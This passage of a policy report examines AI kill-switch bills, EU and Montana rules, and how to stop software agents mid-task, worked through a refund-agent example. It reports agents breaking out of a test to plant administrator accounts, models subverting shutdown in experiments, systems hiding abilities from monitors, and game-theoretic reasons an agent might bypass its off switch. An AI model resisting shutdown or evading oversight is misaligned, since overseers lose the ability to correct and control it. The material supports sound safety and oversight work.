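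The bill is less clear about whether it covers models that a company uses only internally. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the covered systems as those offered to third parties, but the definition of a covered system is based only on the cost of computing. So once a company qualifies through a product it sells, its unreleased models might count too.

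### Four capabilities

The department would also have 90 days to write a rule requiring each company to be able to do four things:

- stop inference, which means running a trained model to produce output
- end users' access to the system
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
- shut the system down

The bill does not explain how shutting down differs from stopping inference. Suspending a pattern of use is the most precise of the four actions. A company could, for example, block every session that was scanning other companies' networks and leave the rest running.

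None of these capabilities covers what an agent has already set up elsewhere, such as the 22 administrator accounts that OpenAI had to remove in July. The department could perhaps order a cleanup in an emergency, because the bill does not limit its orders to the four capabilities, but a company would have no duty to prepare for one.

The bill also describes gentler measures for when there is evidence of a credible risk. A company could slow the model down, give it less computing power, disable one of its abilities, suspend it, or move the work that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version. The department must consider whether to require these measures and whether they could disrupt critical infrastructure. It does not have to require any of them, so a company might have an off switch but no backup.

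The bill does not itself require companies to test their switches before an emergency. CISA would publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down. These are due 180 days after enactment, three months after the deadline for the binding rule, so companies might have to build the switch before they had official guidance on how.

### What would count as an incident

The department could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. An incident is covered if someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut a system down; if a system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; if a system's unintended conduct causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage; or if there is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

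That last category is very broad because it has no minimum level of harm. An agent that kept deleting a user's emails after she told it to stop might fit, depending on what counts as a "goal". The department must act proportionately, which should keep it from shutting down a whole model over such an incident, but the company might still have to report it.

In another respect the power is narrow, because a dangerous system that has not yet done anything would not justify an order. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a remedy for both the June and the July incidents, though neither would clearly have qualified. In June, researchers reported a way around a model's safeguards, which does not obviously fit any of the four categories. The July break-in began during a test, and the bill excludes anything that happens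 during "red-teaming or other structured testing".

O'Grady points out that this leaves out the kind of event that alarmed Congress. OpenAI could probably have relied on the exclusion even after its agents reached the internet. One could argue that the exclusion ended at that point, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, but the bill does not define "other structured testing".

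Some exclusion is justified because testers deliberately try to make models hide things and resist shutdown, and a company that had to report every time they succeeded would have a reason to test less. The bill could still protect this testing, and also cover a break-in like July's, by excluding only incidents whose effects stay inside the test environment.

### The emergency order

The Secretary of Homeland Security would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order, but would not need their agreement. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and its operating records, confirm that it had complied and, where practicable, tell users how the order affects them. The department would verify compliance by audit, inspection or other forensic review.

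| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Company reports a covered incident | 15 days after learning of it |
| Company preserves records, notifies users and confirms compliance | As soon as practicable |
| Company asks the department to reconsider | 48 hours after the order |
| Department decides on the request | Five days; silence counts as refusal |
| Company petitions a federal appeals court | 60 days after the order |
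| Department reports to Congress | None |

The order stays in force while the department reconsiders it. That makes sense in an emergency, since otherwise a company could keep a dangerous model running just by objecting.

Fifteen days is a long time to wait for a report that might lead to an emergency order. OpenAI took ten days to shut down its agents in July, so a company that used the full 15 days could finish a similar shutdown before the government heard about the incident.

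The bill also has no procedure for lifting an order. A company may ask for reconsideration only in the first 48 hours, when it may not yet know what went wrong. If the company finds and fixes the fault three weeks later, the department could presumably withdraw the order, but the bill sets no test for doing so and no deadline for reviewing the order.

### Would the penalties work?

A company that broke the rules could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. For the smallest covered company, with $500 million in annual revenue from its system, $20 million is almost 15 days' revenue. A company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from its system could cover the daily fine with that day's revenue, so the fine alone might not make it obey. The department could also ask the Attorney General to sue the company, and a court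 order would probably be harder to ignore than a fine.

A clause meant to protect companies from penalties for trivial errors creates a more serious weakness. It excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, the clause could let a company whose kill switch failed during an emergency, as OpenAI's reportedly did in September, avoid any penalty by repairing the switch within a month. Congress could fix this by excluding violations of an emergency order from the exemption.

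### Where the American bills stand

H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress. The bill will lapse if it has not become law when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Lieu would then have to reintroduce it under a new number, and the committee would have to start over.

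Starting over might not hurt the bill much. House Democrats take control of the chamber in January, and on 18 November they elected Lieu to chair their caucus, their fourth-highest leadership post. But the bill would still need the Senate's approval and the president's signature.

It may also become part of a larger dispute over whether states can regulate AI. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan House bill, would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that would keep state laws more protective than the federal one. Lieu would also let states go beyond the federal standard, according to Broadband Breakfast.

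Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed an AI Emergency Button Act. It would require advanced models sold in the United States to have a kill switch but would let the companies decide when to use it. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it and proposed a committee to study the risks instead, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy replied that another study could mean more delay.

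A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders goes further by creating an agency to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities from AI systems, including the ability to subvert shutdown commands, according to his office's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*. This would address the risk that a system could subvert its off switch, but it requires a reliable way to detect and remove that ability.

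### The European Union's stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a "high-risk" system be able to interrupt it, where appropriate and proportionate, with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Most of the systems this concerns do not have to meet the requirement yet.

The American bill does not require a safe state. The AI Act requires one but does not define it, and which state is safe depends on what the system was doing. A program that ranks job applicants can stop, but if a program controls the pumps in a waterworks, the pumps may have to keep running while a person takes over.

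Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. The high-risk categories include employment, credit, law enforcement and safety functions in critical infrastructure. An agent that sorts email would normally fall outside them, even if it ran on the same model as one that screens job applicants.

The duties for these uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. High-risk AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules has until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the delay affects most of the obligations in Chapter III of the Act, which includes Article 14.

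Article 93 gives the European Commission a different power, over general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots and software agents. The Commission can request that a provider comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine providers that don't comply with these requests. Before making a request, it may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding.

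Article 93 mainly concerns whether a model may stay on the market. It does not require a company to build an off switch, and a company can take a model off the market without being able to stop a particular run within seconds. The procedure suits a model that has turned out to be too risky to sell, but it is probably too slow for an agent that is breaking into another company's servers.

### Montana's law on critical infrastructure

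Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly protects people's right to own and use computing equipment, but it also covers AI that controls critical infrastructure. As introduced, the bill required whoever deployed such a system to be able to disable it and return the infrastructure to human control within a reasonable time. It also called for a fallback plan so that the facility could keep operating without the AI.

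The final text seems to have dropped both requirements. It requires the deployer to write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognized framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. An off switch would be a sensible part of such a policy, but the law does not specifically require one.

### The kill function for trading software

Since January 2018, European financial law has required investment firms that use trading algorithms to have a "kill functionality". Under Article 12 of Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues it is connected to.

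The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can cancel one faulty program's orders and leave the others alone. The firm's compliance staff must either have access to the kill function or be in contact at all times with someone who does.

The kill function cancels orders that nobody has accepted yet. It does not reverse completed trades, so the firm still owns whatever its algorithm has bought. Suppose an algorithm buys €10 million of shares and places an order to sell futures, which would protect the firm if prices fell. If the firm uses the kill function before anyone accepts the futures order, it keeps the shares but loses the protection. If the shares then fell 3%, the firm would lose €300,000.

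The regulation deals with this problem separately in Article 14, which requires firms to have a policy for using the kill function, other ways to manage their outstanding orders and positions, and a way to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading. Someone at the firm must therefore be ready to sell those shares, or protect them by hand, after the software has stopped. The American bill has no comparable requirement for unfinished work, although its option of moving work to a backup system comes close.

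### Replacing a dangerous model with a weaker one

Under a proposal known as "safe fallback", regulators would require providers of widely used AI models to prepare and test a backup in advance, much as hospitals must have a backup power supply. If a model became dangerous, its provider would shut it down and temporarily switch users to a weaker model that it trusted more.

For example, suppose a company uses an AI model to watch for cyberattacks, and the provider learns that copies of the model are planning an attack together. The provider sends the company's requests to the previous model and reformats them to suit it. The company calls in security staff to make up for the older model's weaknesses. After the provider finds and fixes the problem, it brings the newer model back.

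The argument is partly economic. Suppose that shutting a model down causes disruption worth $C$, that leaving it on could cause harm worth $H$, and that the probability of this harm is $p$. Shutting it down is worthwhile if

$$p > \frac{C}{H}.$$

If a shutdown would cost $50 million in disruption and the harm it would prevent is $1 billion, a 5% risk of that harm is enough to justify the shutdown. A fallback that preserves 80% of the service reduces the disruption to $10 million, and a 1% risk is then enough.

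A provider may wait much longer than this because other people would suffer most of the harm. If it bore all the losses from the disruption but only a tenth of the harm, it would shut the model down only when the risk exceeded 50%, or 10% if it had a fallback. A fallback would make the provider act sooner, but not soon enough, so a regulator might still have to order the shutdown.

The proposal comes from a blog post whose author had thought about it for only about 15 hours. The author was not confident in it and did not know how it compared with other AI policy priorities. The post leaves open what the replacement should be. If developers had been releasing untrustworthy models for five years before anyone noticed, the last trusted model might be too weak to do the work. A weaker model might also be vulnerable to the same attack as the one it replaced.

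The plan may also be expensive, because a service that can tolerate only seconds of interruption would need idle hardware with the backup model already loaded. And the plan works only while the dangerous model runs on servers that people control, so it would not stop a model that had copied itself elsewhere.

### A switch that attackers could use

O'Grady mainly objects that a mandatory kill switch is a deliberate weakness. Banks, power grids and water systems are starting to depend on AI agents, and an attacker who took over the switch could disable them. O'Grady compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip the following year.

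The comparison is loose. The flaw let users keep the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access, so it did not let outsiders listen in. O'Grady also acknowledges that the chip threatened the secrecy of messages, whereas a kill switch threatens the availability of a service. Under the bill, companies would operate the switch and the government would have no direct connection to it.

The bill would add little new risk for a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer can already turn the model off, as Anthropic did in June. The risk would be greater for a copy running on a customer's own computers, such as in a power station, if the developer had to add a remote control to comply. The bill does not specify how companies should protect their switches from intruders, and adding that seems more useful than dropping the switch requirement.

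### Shutting down things people need

Even a switch that works perfectly could cut off hospitals or utilities. Paul asked whether doctors would have to put a kill switch in software that analyzes prescriptions. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises similar concerns about business continuity.

Paul was objecting to Kennedy's bill. The cost thresholds in Lieu's bill would exempt most makers of medical software, but they don't fully resolve his objection. If a hospital's program relies on another company's large model, the program stops working when the government shuts that model down, no matter who has the switch.

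Supporters can point to the gentler measures and to the department's duty to consider critical infrastructure when it writes its general rule. An emergency order, however, need only be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, with no mention of the damage that the shutdown itself might do. The department could reasonably consider that damage anyway, but Congress could add a sentence requiring it to.

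### Who decides

The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* notes that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. An administration of either party might be tempted to use it to punish a company it disliked. O'Grady thinks the bill gives CISA too much discretion, and the broad definition of loss of control supports this concern.

The requirement to report to Congress and the right to go to court offer some protection against abuse. But the report has no deadline, and a court might take weeks to rule while the model stayed off. Congress could limit abuse without slowing the response to a real emergency by making each order expire after, say, two weeks unless the department renewed it and gave reasons.

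Kennedy's approach avoids the political risk by leaving the decision to the company. But the company loses revenue when it stops its model, while others may bear most of the harm if it doesn't. A company can also misjudge a warning, as OpenAI did on 27 June.

O'Grady also expects foreign governments to avoid American agents that someone in the United States can turn off. This is a real commercial risk, but the June export controls showed that it already exists without the bill. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, predicts the opposite, that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers. Neither offers evidence about what customers have done.

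### A model or a company that does not cooperate

DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) warns that models may one day be able to bypass a kill switch, and notes that the bill would still rely on companies to cooperate. The provisions on audits and penalties partly address the reliance on companies. If a model resists a shutdown, the government could order stronger action, because the bill treats interference with a shutdown as an incident in itself.

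But the order goes to the company, which can only use the controls it has. If the model has copied itself to a server abroad, shutting down the original does not stop the copy. Someone would have to find that server and persuade its owner, or a foreign government, to turn it off.

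## What carries over to software agents and what does not

The main rules and incidents compare as follows.

| Case | Trigger | Who decides | Time allowed | End state | Dependence on a link | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Unresponsive driver or severe failure | The car | At least 10 seconds for the driver; none after a severe failure | Stopped, hazard lights on, system off | None | Engine restart, self-check, driver available |
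| German driverless cars | Fault, limit of the domain, lost link or a person's order | The car, the supervisor or a passenger | No fixed time | Stopped in the safest place possible | Losing the link triggers the stop | Supervisor examines the cause; after a defect, repair comes first |
| Cruise, October 2023 | Collision | The car | 0.05 seconds at rest | Stopped on top of a pedestrian | None | No check, so the car moved again by itself |
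| Waymo, December 2025 | Doubt about a dark signal | A remote assistant | No published limit | Waiting, sometimes in a junction | The car waits until someone answers | The assistant's answer |
| OpenAI's 30-minute rule | Severe alert from a monitor | Staff on call | 30 minutes to send the alert, 30 to check it | Run paused | Staff need a working stop control | No definite test published |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Covered incident | Secretary of Homeland Security | 15 days for the company's report | Whatever the order requires | Reaches only systems the company controls | No test |

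The rules for cars describe an end state and a restart test, though sometimes in vague wording. The AI rows include triggers and deadlines but little about the state the system should end up in or who may restart it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) found the same gap in a survey of forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none specifies who may return a system to service or on what evidence.

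### A refund agent stopped halfway

OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023) is an early statement of the problem. In its example, an agent is arranging a five-person meeting and has sent two invitations when someone turns it off. The two invitees now expect a meeting that may never happen. OpenAI suggested that agents prepare for this, for example with a script that would tell them the agent has stopped.

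The problem is harder when the agent handles money. Suppose a shop recalls a kettle and has an agent refund €40 to each of 1,000 customers, at ten refunds a minute. The agent has issued 600 refunds and requested the 601st, but the payment company has not yet responded. One helper agent is emailing customers that their money is on its way, and another is updating the shop's accounts. An employee then notices refunds to people who never bought the kettle. There turn out to be 50 such refunds.

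The staff could kill the agent's process. This prevents refund 602, but the 600 completed refunds stand, including €2,000 for people who should not have received anything. Refund 601 may or may not go through. If the helpers run as separate processes, they keep running, and the other 399 customers may get emails promising refunds that nobody is sending.

They could instead let the agent finish its current step. The agent would wait for the payment company's answer, record it, stop its helpers and exit. The shop would then know whom it has paid, but stopping would take a few seconds longer. Like the ten seconds a lane-keeping car gives its driver, this delay makes sense only while the operator still trusts the system.

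A third choice is to reverse refunds with compensating actions, which are later steps that undo the effects of earlier ones. Reversing all 600 would take money from 550 people who were entitled to it, so the shop should reverse only the 50 mistakes. If 45 of those customers pay the money back and five don't, the shop is still €200 short. The 45 also have two extra entries on their bank statements and an email about a refund that the shop took back. *POLAR* (2026) cites a definition from classical planning research under which an action is reversible if some later sequence of actions restores the initial state. Even the 45 repaid refunds don't quite meet that definition, because the bank entries and emails remain.

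Finally, the staff could hand the job to a simple script that checks each name against the sales records and pays customers who have not already received a refund. The script will do the same thing every time, but it will repeat any mistakes in the sales records. A more modest script, closer to OpenAI's, would only tell the remaining customers about the delay. OpenAI acknowledged that some fallbacks might be so complicated that they need another agent, which then needs its own stopping plan.

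| Choice | Refunds afterward | Refund 601 | Helpers | Work left for staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the process | 600 stand, 50 of them wrong | Unknown | May still be running | Find the helpers, settle 601, recover €2,000, pay the rest |
| Finish the current step | 600 or 601 stand, at least 50 of them wrong | Known | Stopped, if the agent stops them | Recover €2,000, pay the rest |
| Reverse the mistakes | 550 correct ones stand, and most of the others come back | Still needs settling | Need stopping first | Pursue failed repayments, correct the emails, pay the rest |
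| Hand over to a script | Every entitled customer has a refund if the records are right; 50 wrong ones stand | Script asks the payment company | Need stopping first | Recover €2,000 |

The shop can combine these options. It could block new payments, settle refund 601, stop the helpers, reverse the 50 mistakes and then let the script pay everyone else. The order matters more than which single option is best, because if the reversal starts while the accounts helper is still making changes, it may use the wrong list.

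### Why a stop may not stop the payments

Perez lists six places where someone can halt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. Halting it at any of these leaves something running or unfinished. If the model stops producing output, instructions it has already issued may still take effect. If one tool becomes unavailable, the program may try another. Cutting the power may destroy the records that staff need to find out what happened. According to Perez, no halt stops pending actions or reverses completed changes.

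The best place to stop the refund agent is its connection to the payment company. Canceling the agent's payment credential prevents refund 602 whatever the model outputs, provided the agent has no other credential. Canceling the credential doesn't recall refund 601 if the payment company has already accepted it.

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether common agent software stops when told to. Khan's definition of a real stop has four conditions:

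- While a run waits for a person's approval, none of its controlled actions takes effect.
- An action that the person rejects never takes effect.
- When the run resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
- After the operator sees that the run has stopped or timed out, no further action takes effect.

None of the six frameworks Khan tested met all four conditions. Five let a person approve an action in advance, but in all five, a request for approval paused only one branch of the work while a parallel action went ahead. The shop's staff could reject a refund and find that the email announcing it had already gone out.

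Khan also ran live models on unmodified frameworks, and an action slipped through in this way in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more realistic customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so the fault did not appear. An operator could therefore test an agent on ordinary work and never discover the gap in its approval step. Khan proposes a gate outside the framework that every outward action must pass through. In the tests, it blocked all the violations, provided that no action could bypass it.

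### Undoing actions and holding them back

Researchers have borrowed several methods from databases. The idea of compensating actions for long operations goes back to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem, who called these operations sagas. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) treats a whole task as a unit that becomes final if it meets its conditions and otherwise has its effects undone or compensated for.

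*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's actions by whether they can be undone and whether they can wait. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. The bookings go ahead immediately, and the system cancels them in reverse order if a later step fails. The email can't be undone, so the system holds it until the bookings are final. *Cordon* (Chen, 2026) holds outward actions in a similar "outbox".

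The shop could hold each email until the payment company confirms the refund. It could also group refunds into batches of 50 and release each batch only after a check. Larger batches would give staff more time to find mistakes but make customers wait longer.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested their system on simulated retail tasks with faults injected into 30% of tool calls. It completed 57% of tasks without leaving unwanted effects behind, while most alternatives completed 0% to 7%. Restoring the agent from a saved state did about as well, at 53%. In a separate test, their system blocked all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should have. These results depend on someone classifying each action correctly, since an email mislabeled as reversible would go out immediately.

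Their system also labels what remains after a task fails. An outcome is clean if the compensating action worked, leaked if an irreversible effect reached the outside world, and unresolved if the compensation failed or left a cost. In the shop, the emails already sent are leaked and the five unpaid reversals are unresolved. This list is more useful to staff than a message that the agent has stopped.

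Someone must also decide who carries out the reversals. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) proposes software that logs the agent's actions and reverses them, starting with the most recent, so that recovery doesn't depend on the model's reasoning. *Agent libOS* (2026) requires separate authorization for a compensating action. Both precautions make sense for the refund agent, because an agent that misidentified 50 customers could misidentify them again when taking the money back.

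All these methods need a compensating action that exists and works. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists this as a remaining assumption of one such system. It also treats permission and reversibility as independent guarantees, so an agent may have permission to do something that nobody can undo. Many systems have no way to undo anything. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

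### A stopping plan for the refund agent

The vocabulary for cars can help the shop write a plan before the agent starts.

**Operating domain.** The agent may refund only customers in the sales records, at most €40 each and €40,000 in total. It may use no more than two helpers, may work only while a member of staff is on duty, and must pause for review after every 50 refunds. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes a general version of this review rule, in which an agent may take a given number of steps alone only if experience shows that slightly shorter sequences carry very little risk. The paper is concerned with human extinction, but the idea suits small tasks too.

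A review every 50 refunds would limit the loss between reviews to €2,000. About one refund in twelve was wrong, so the first batch would probably have contained about four mistakes. A reviewer who checked ten names at random would have had about a 60% chance of finding at least one mistake, and checking all 50 would have found them all. The number of steps is a crude measure of risk, because fifty refunds to known customers are probably less risky than one change to the list of people who may receive them.

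**Triggers.** The agent's payments stop if it tries to refund someone who is not in the records or pay anyone twice, if the payment company stops responding, or if a staff member orders it. Ordinary software should check these conditions, because the agent may not notice its own mistake. The agent can also have its own trigger. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) tested instructions telling agents to quit if they could not rule out harm from any available action or needed more information to act safely. This is similar to a car detecting that it has reached the edge of its domain. According to *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), such instructions improved safety with almost no loss of helpfulness, but they work only when the agent recognizes that it is unsure.

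**Stopping procedure.** The order of the steps matters:

1. Cancel the agent's and helpers' access to payments and email.
2. Stop the helpers and hold any queued work.
3. Ask the payment company what happened to refund 601.
4. Save the records where the agent cannot change them.
5. Send a prepared message to customers who are still waiting.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends that stop controls operate outside the agent's reasoning, with steps from slowing the agent to shutting it down completely. It makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary. The shop and the payment company would need to agree in advance which of them has that responsibility.

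In the end state, no agent or helper can issue a refund, and every customer's record is marked "refunded", "not refunded" or "unknown". A named person is responsible for resolving each unknown case. This is the closest equivalent to a car stopped on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on, but unlike the car's end state, it has to be defined anew for each kind of task.

The agent may restart only after someone who did not run it has explained the 50 mistakes and the status of every record is known. Staff then approve the next ten refunds individually. A test scenario in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) applies a similar standard to the agent's own behavior. An agent fails if it resumes without clearance, or if it acknowledges the interruption but keeps working.

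An agent restarted from a saved state can repeat actions it has already taken. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, made an agent crash after a simulated payment and restored it to its state just before the payment. The payment went through again in all ten trials, because the agent gave it a new reference number and the simulated bank treated it as a different transaction. None of the 12 agent frameworks they surveyed guaranteed that an action would happen only once.

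Customer 601 could therefore receive €80. As a simple precaution, ordinary software could derive each reference number from the customer's order number. A repeated request would then carry the same number, and the payment company could reject it. Approvals need similar care, since Zheng and colleagues also showed that a restored agent could reuse a single-use approval if the service receiving it did not record which approvals it had already accepted.

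### Where agents differ from cars

The plan works because the refund agent has a narrow job. A stopped car is at least no longer moving, wherever it is, but an agent that has stopped computing may leave behind a paid deposit, half a database update or a meeting that two people still plan to attend. Perez compares this to a chemical plant, where cutting the power may cause the explosion the operators wanted to prevent, so they have to follow a written sequence. Even when a US court orders a dangerous workplace to stop, federal law allows time to stop in a "safe and orderly manner". The chemical plant is a better comparison for the refund agent than a car that pulls over.

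Irreversible actions are a problem for both cars and agents. A car can't undo a collision, but most of what it does before stopping doesn't need to be undone. With an agent, most of the problem may be what it did before it stopped. Perez suggests delaying when selected actions become final, for example by holding transfers or keeping deleted files recoverable. If the payment company had held each refund for an hour, the shop could have canceled all 600. But Perez would limit such delays to actions whose potential harm justifies them, and would make exceptions where waiting is dangerous.

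A car is also in only one place, while an agent can start helpers, and a copy of its model can run on another company's servers. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that a user should be able to stop every helper an agent has started. That requires a complete list of helpers, which OpenAI seems to have lacked in July 2026. One alternative is permission that expires unless someone renews it. A helper that nobody remembered would then lose access to payments within, say, ten minutes. Perez describes proposals to build a similar control into processors. The German rule for a lost radio link works on the same principle and has the same drawback. If the renewal service failed, every agent would stop at once, and OpenAI foresaw the kind of overload that would follow. If a bank's loan chatbots normally fail 1% of the time and then all fail together, the staff who handle failures have a hundred times as much work.

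Speed is an obvious difference, though it is partly under the operator's control. If an agent issues $r$ refunds a minute of $a$ euros each, and it takes $t$ minutes to detect a problem, decide and stop, the shop may pay out

$$L = r \times a \times t$$

before the payments end. At ten refunds a minute and an hour's delay, which OpenAI's two 30-minute targets would allow, that is €24,000. A limit of one refund a minute would reduce it to €2,400, but the whole job would take nearly 17 hours instead of an hour and 40 minutes. Slowing a car on a motorway creates a danger of its own. Slowing the refund agent mostly makes customers wait, so agents have an advantage here that many operators could use.

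Stopping a model can affect far more people than stopping a car, or even a fleet. Perez imagines an agent that diverts power from a country's desalination plants. Stopping the agent doesn't restart the plants, and people may be without drinking water for days. Perez therefore wants to require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service without AI, such as sorting patients by urgency or authorizing payments. Unlike a car's passengers, who can usually find another ride, a hospital can't improvise a replacement for software it has relied on for years.

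### A system that opposes the stop

A capable agent might recognize that a stop would prevent it from finishing its task and try to avoid it, whereas only momentum works against a car's brakes. In experiments, some AI models have subverted a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of trials despite instructions to allow shutdown, although Perez notes that nobody knows how common this is in real use.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. The machine has three options. It can act immediately and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. The action has a value $U$ to the human, which the machine does not know for certain, and switching off has a value of zero. A perfectly rational human allows the action only when $U$ is positive. If the machine wants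 what is best for the human, proposing the action is never worse than the alternatives, because

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

Suppose the refund agent estimates an 80% chance that the next batch is correct and would gain the shop 100 points, and a 20% chance that it is wrong and would lose the shop 200. Acting immediately is worth $0.8\times100-0.2\times200=40$ points on average. If a perfect reviewer blocks the bad batches, the average rises to $0.8\times100=80$, so the agent gains 40 points from having an off switch.

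Real reviewers make mistakes. If the reviewer decides wrongly with probability $e$, letting them decide is worth

$$0.8\times100(1-e)-0.2\times200e = 80-120e,$$

which is better than acting immediately only if $e$ is less than one third. If the agent is certain that the batch is correct, acting is worth 100 and asking is worth only $100(1-e)$, so any chance of a mistake gives it a reason to bypass the reviewer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but uncertainty and human error pull in the same directions. Their own example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where a big red off switch within the child's reach would be irresponsible.

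*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) later proved that when the human is fallible, the machine will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty may not be enough. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a machine that is too uncertain checks with the human so often that it becomes too inefficient to be useful. A more basic limit is that the game assumes a machine whose goal is already to do what is best for the human, and building such a machine is a large part of the original problem.

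Another approach is to make an agent corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown without resisting. This is harder than adding a rule. In 2015, Soares and colleagues tried to modify an agent's goals so that it would allow shutdown but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, their best result was an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Perez summarizes theorems by Elliott Thornley showing that agents meeting seemingly modest conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when doing so leaves them somewhat worse off.

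A penalty for resisting doesn't fully solve this either. If an agent loses 1,000 points for ignoring a stop, it will still ignore one to finish a task worth 1,001. Benavoli and colleagues proved that the penalty would have to be infinitely large, so the designer must rank obeying the stop above every other goal. OpenAI suggested much the same in 2023, but said this might not be feasible for an agent helping in a life-threatening emergency. That exception seems reasonable, but an agent that can decide what counts as an emergency may also be able to decide that it doesn't have to stop.

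In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) proposes making shutdown the AI's main goal and useful work its secondary goal. The AI sits in a deliberately weak enclosure inside a much stronger one, with its off switch between the two. An AI of ordinary ability can't reach the switch, so it does the work, but one with a dangerous ability can break out of the weak enclosure and immediately switches itself off. For example, if the designers worry about unrestricted internet access, they can set up a web page that shuts the AI down as soon as it visits.

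A car performs its fallback when it cannot do everything it needs to. Conitzer's proposed AI would instead stop when it can do more than its designers expected, a trigger that cars have no reason to include. The proposal is untested, and Conitzer raises several objections to it. The AI might shut itself down in a destructive way, or first create other AI systems to make sure it stays off. People might defeat the purpose by restarting it each time with a stronger inner enclosure. They might also depend on it for years before it found the off switch.

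Two of these objections raise problems that the refund shop also faces, namely how to stop helpers and how to decide when a restart is justified. Conitzer's proposal therefore still requires a stopping plan, and at most it makes the AI willing to trigger that plan.

Perez's more practical conclusion is to put the stop where the agent can't reach it. A model can produce text refusing to shut down, but the text has an effect only if a program acts on it, and an operator can cut off that program's access. This is a strong argument for external controls, provided the agent can't obtain the credentials for them.

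An agent can also stop too readily. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. An external control should therefore check who is giving the order and whether that person is authorized to give it, much as a driverless car company has to check whether a caller is really a firefighter.

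### Is the car a useful model?

The car model is useful because it makes an operator answer questions that are easy to put off, such as what state the system should end in and who may restart it. The refund plan answers these questions, and most of its measures would have helped even though processing refunds is very different from driving. Operators of software agents can also learn from the failures of driverless cars, such as those in the San Francisco blackout, and avoid repeating them.

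The argument against using driverless cars as a model is that it makes stopping look like the end of the problem. A regulator who pictures a car on the hard shoulder may require an AI system to halt "in a safe state" and assume that someone will know what that means. The model also leaves out the agent's helpers and copies, which may keep running after it stops. Most seriously, it accounts only for malfunctions. An AI agent might study the fallback and look for a way around it, which engineers designing a fallback for a car don't have to consider.

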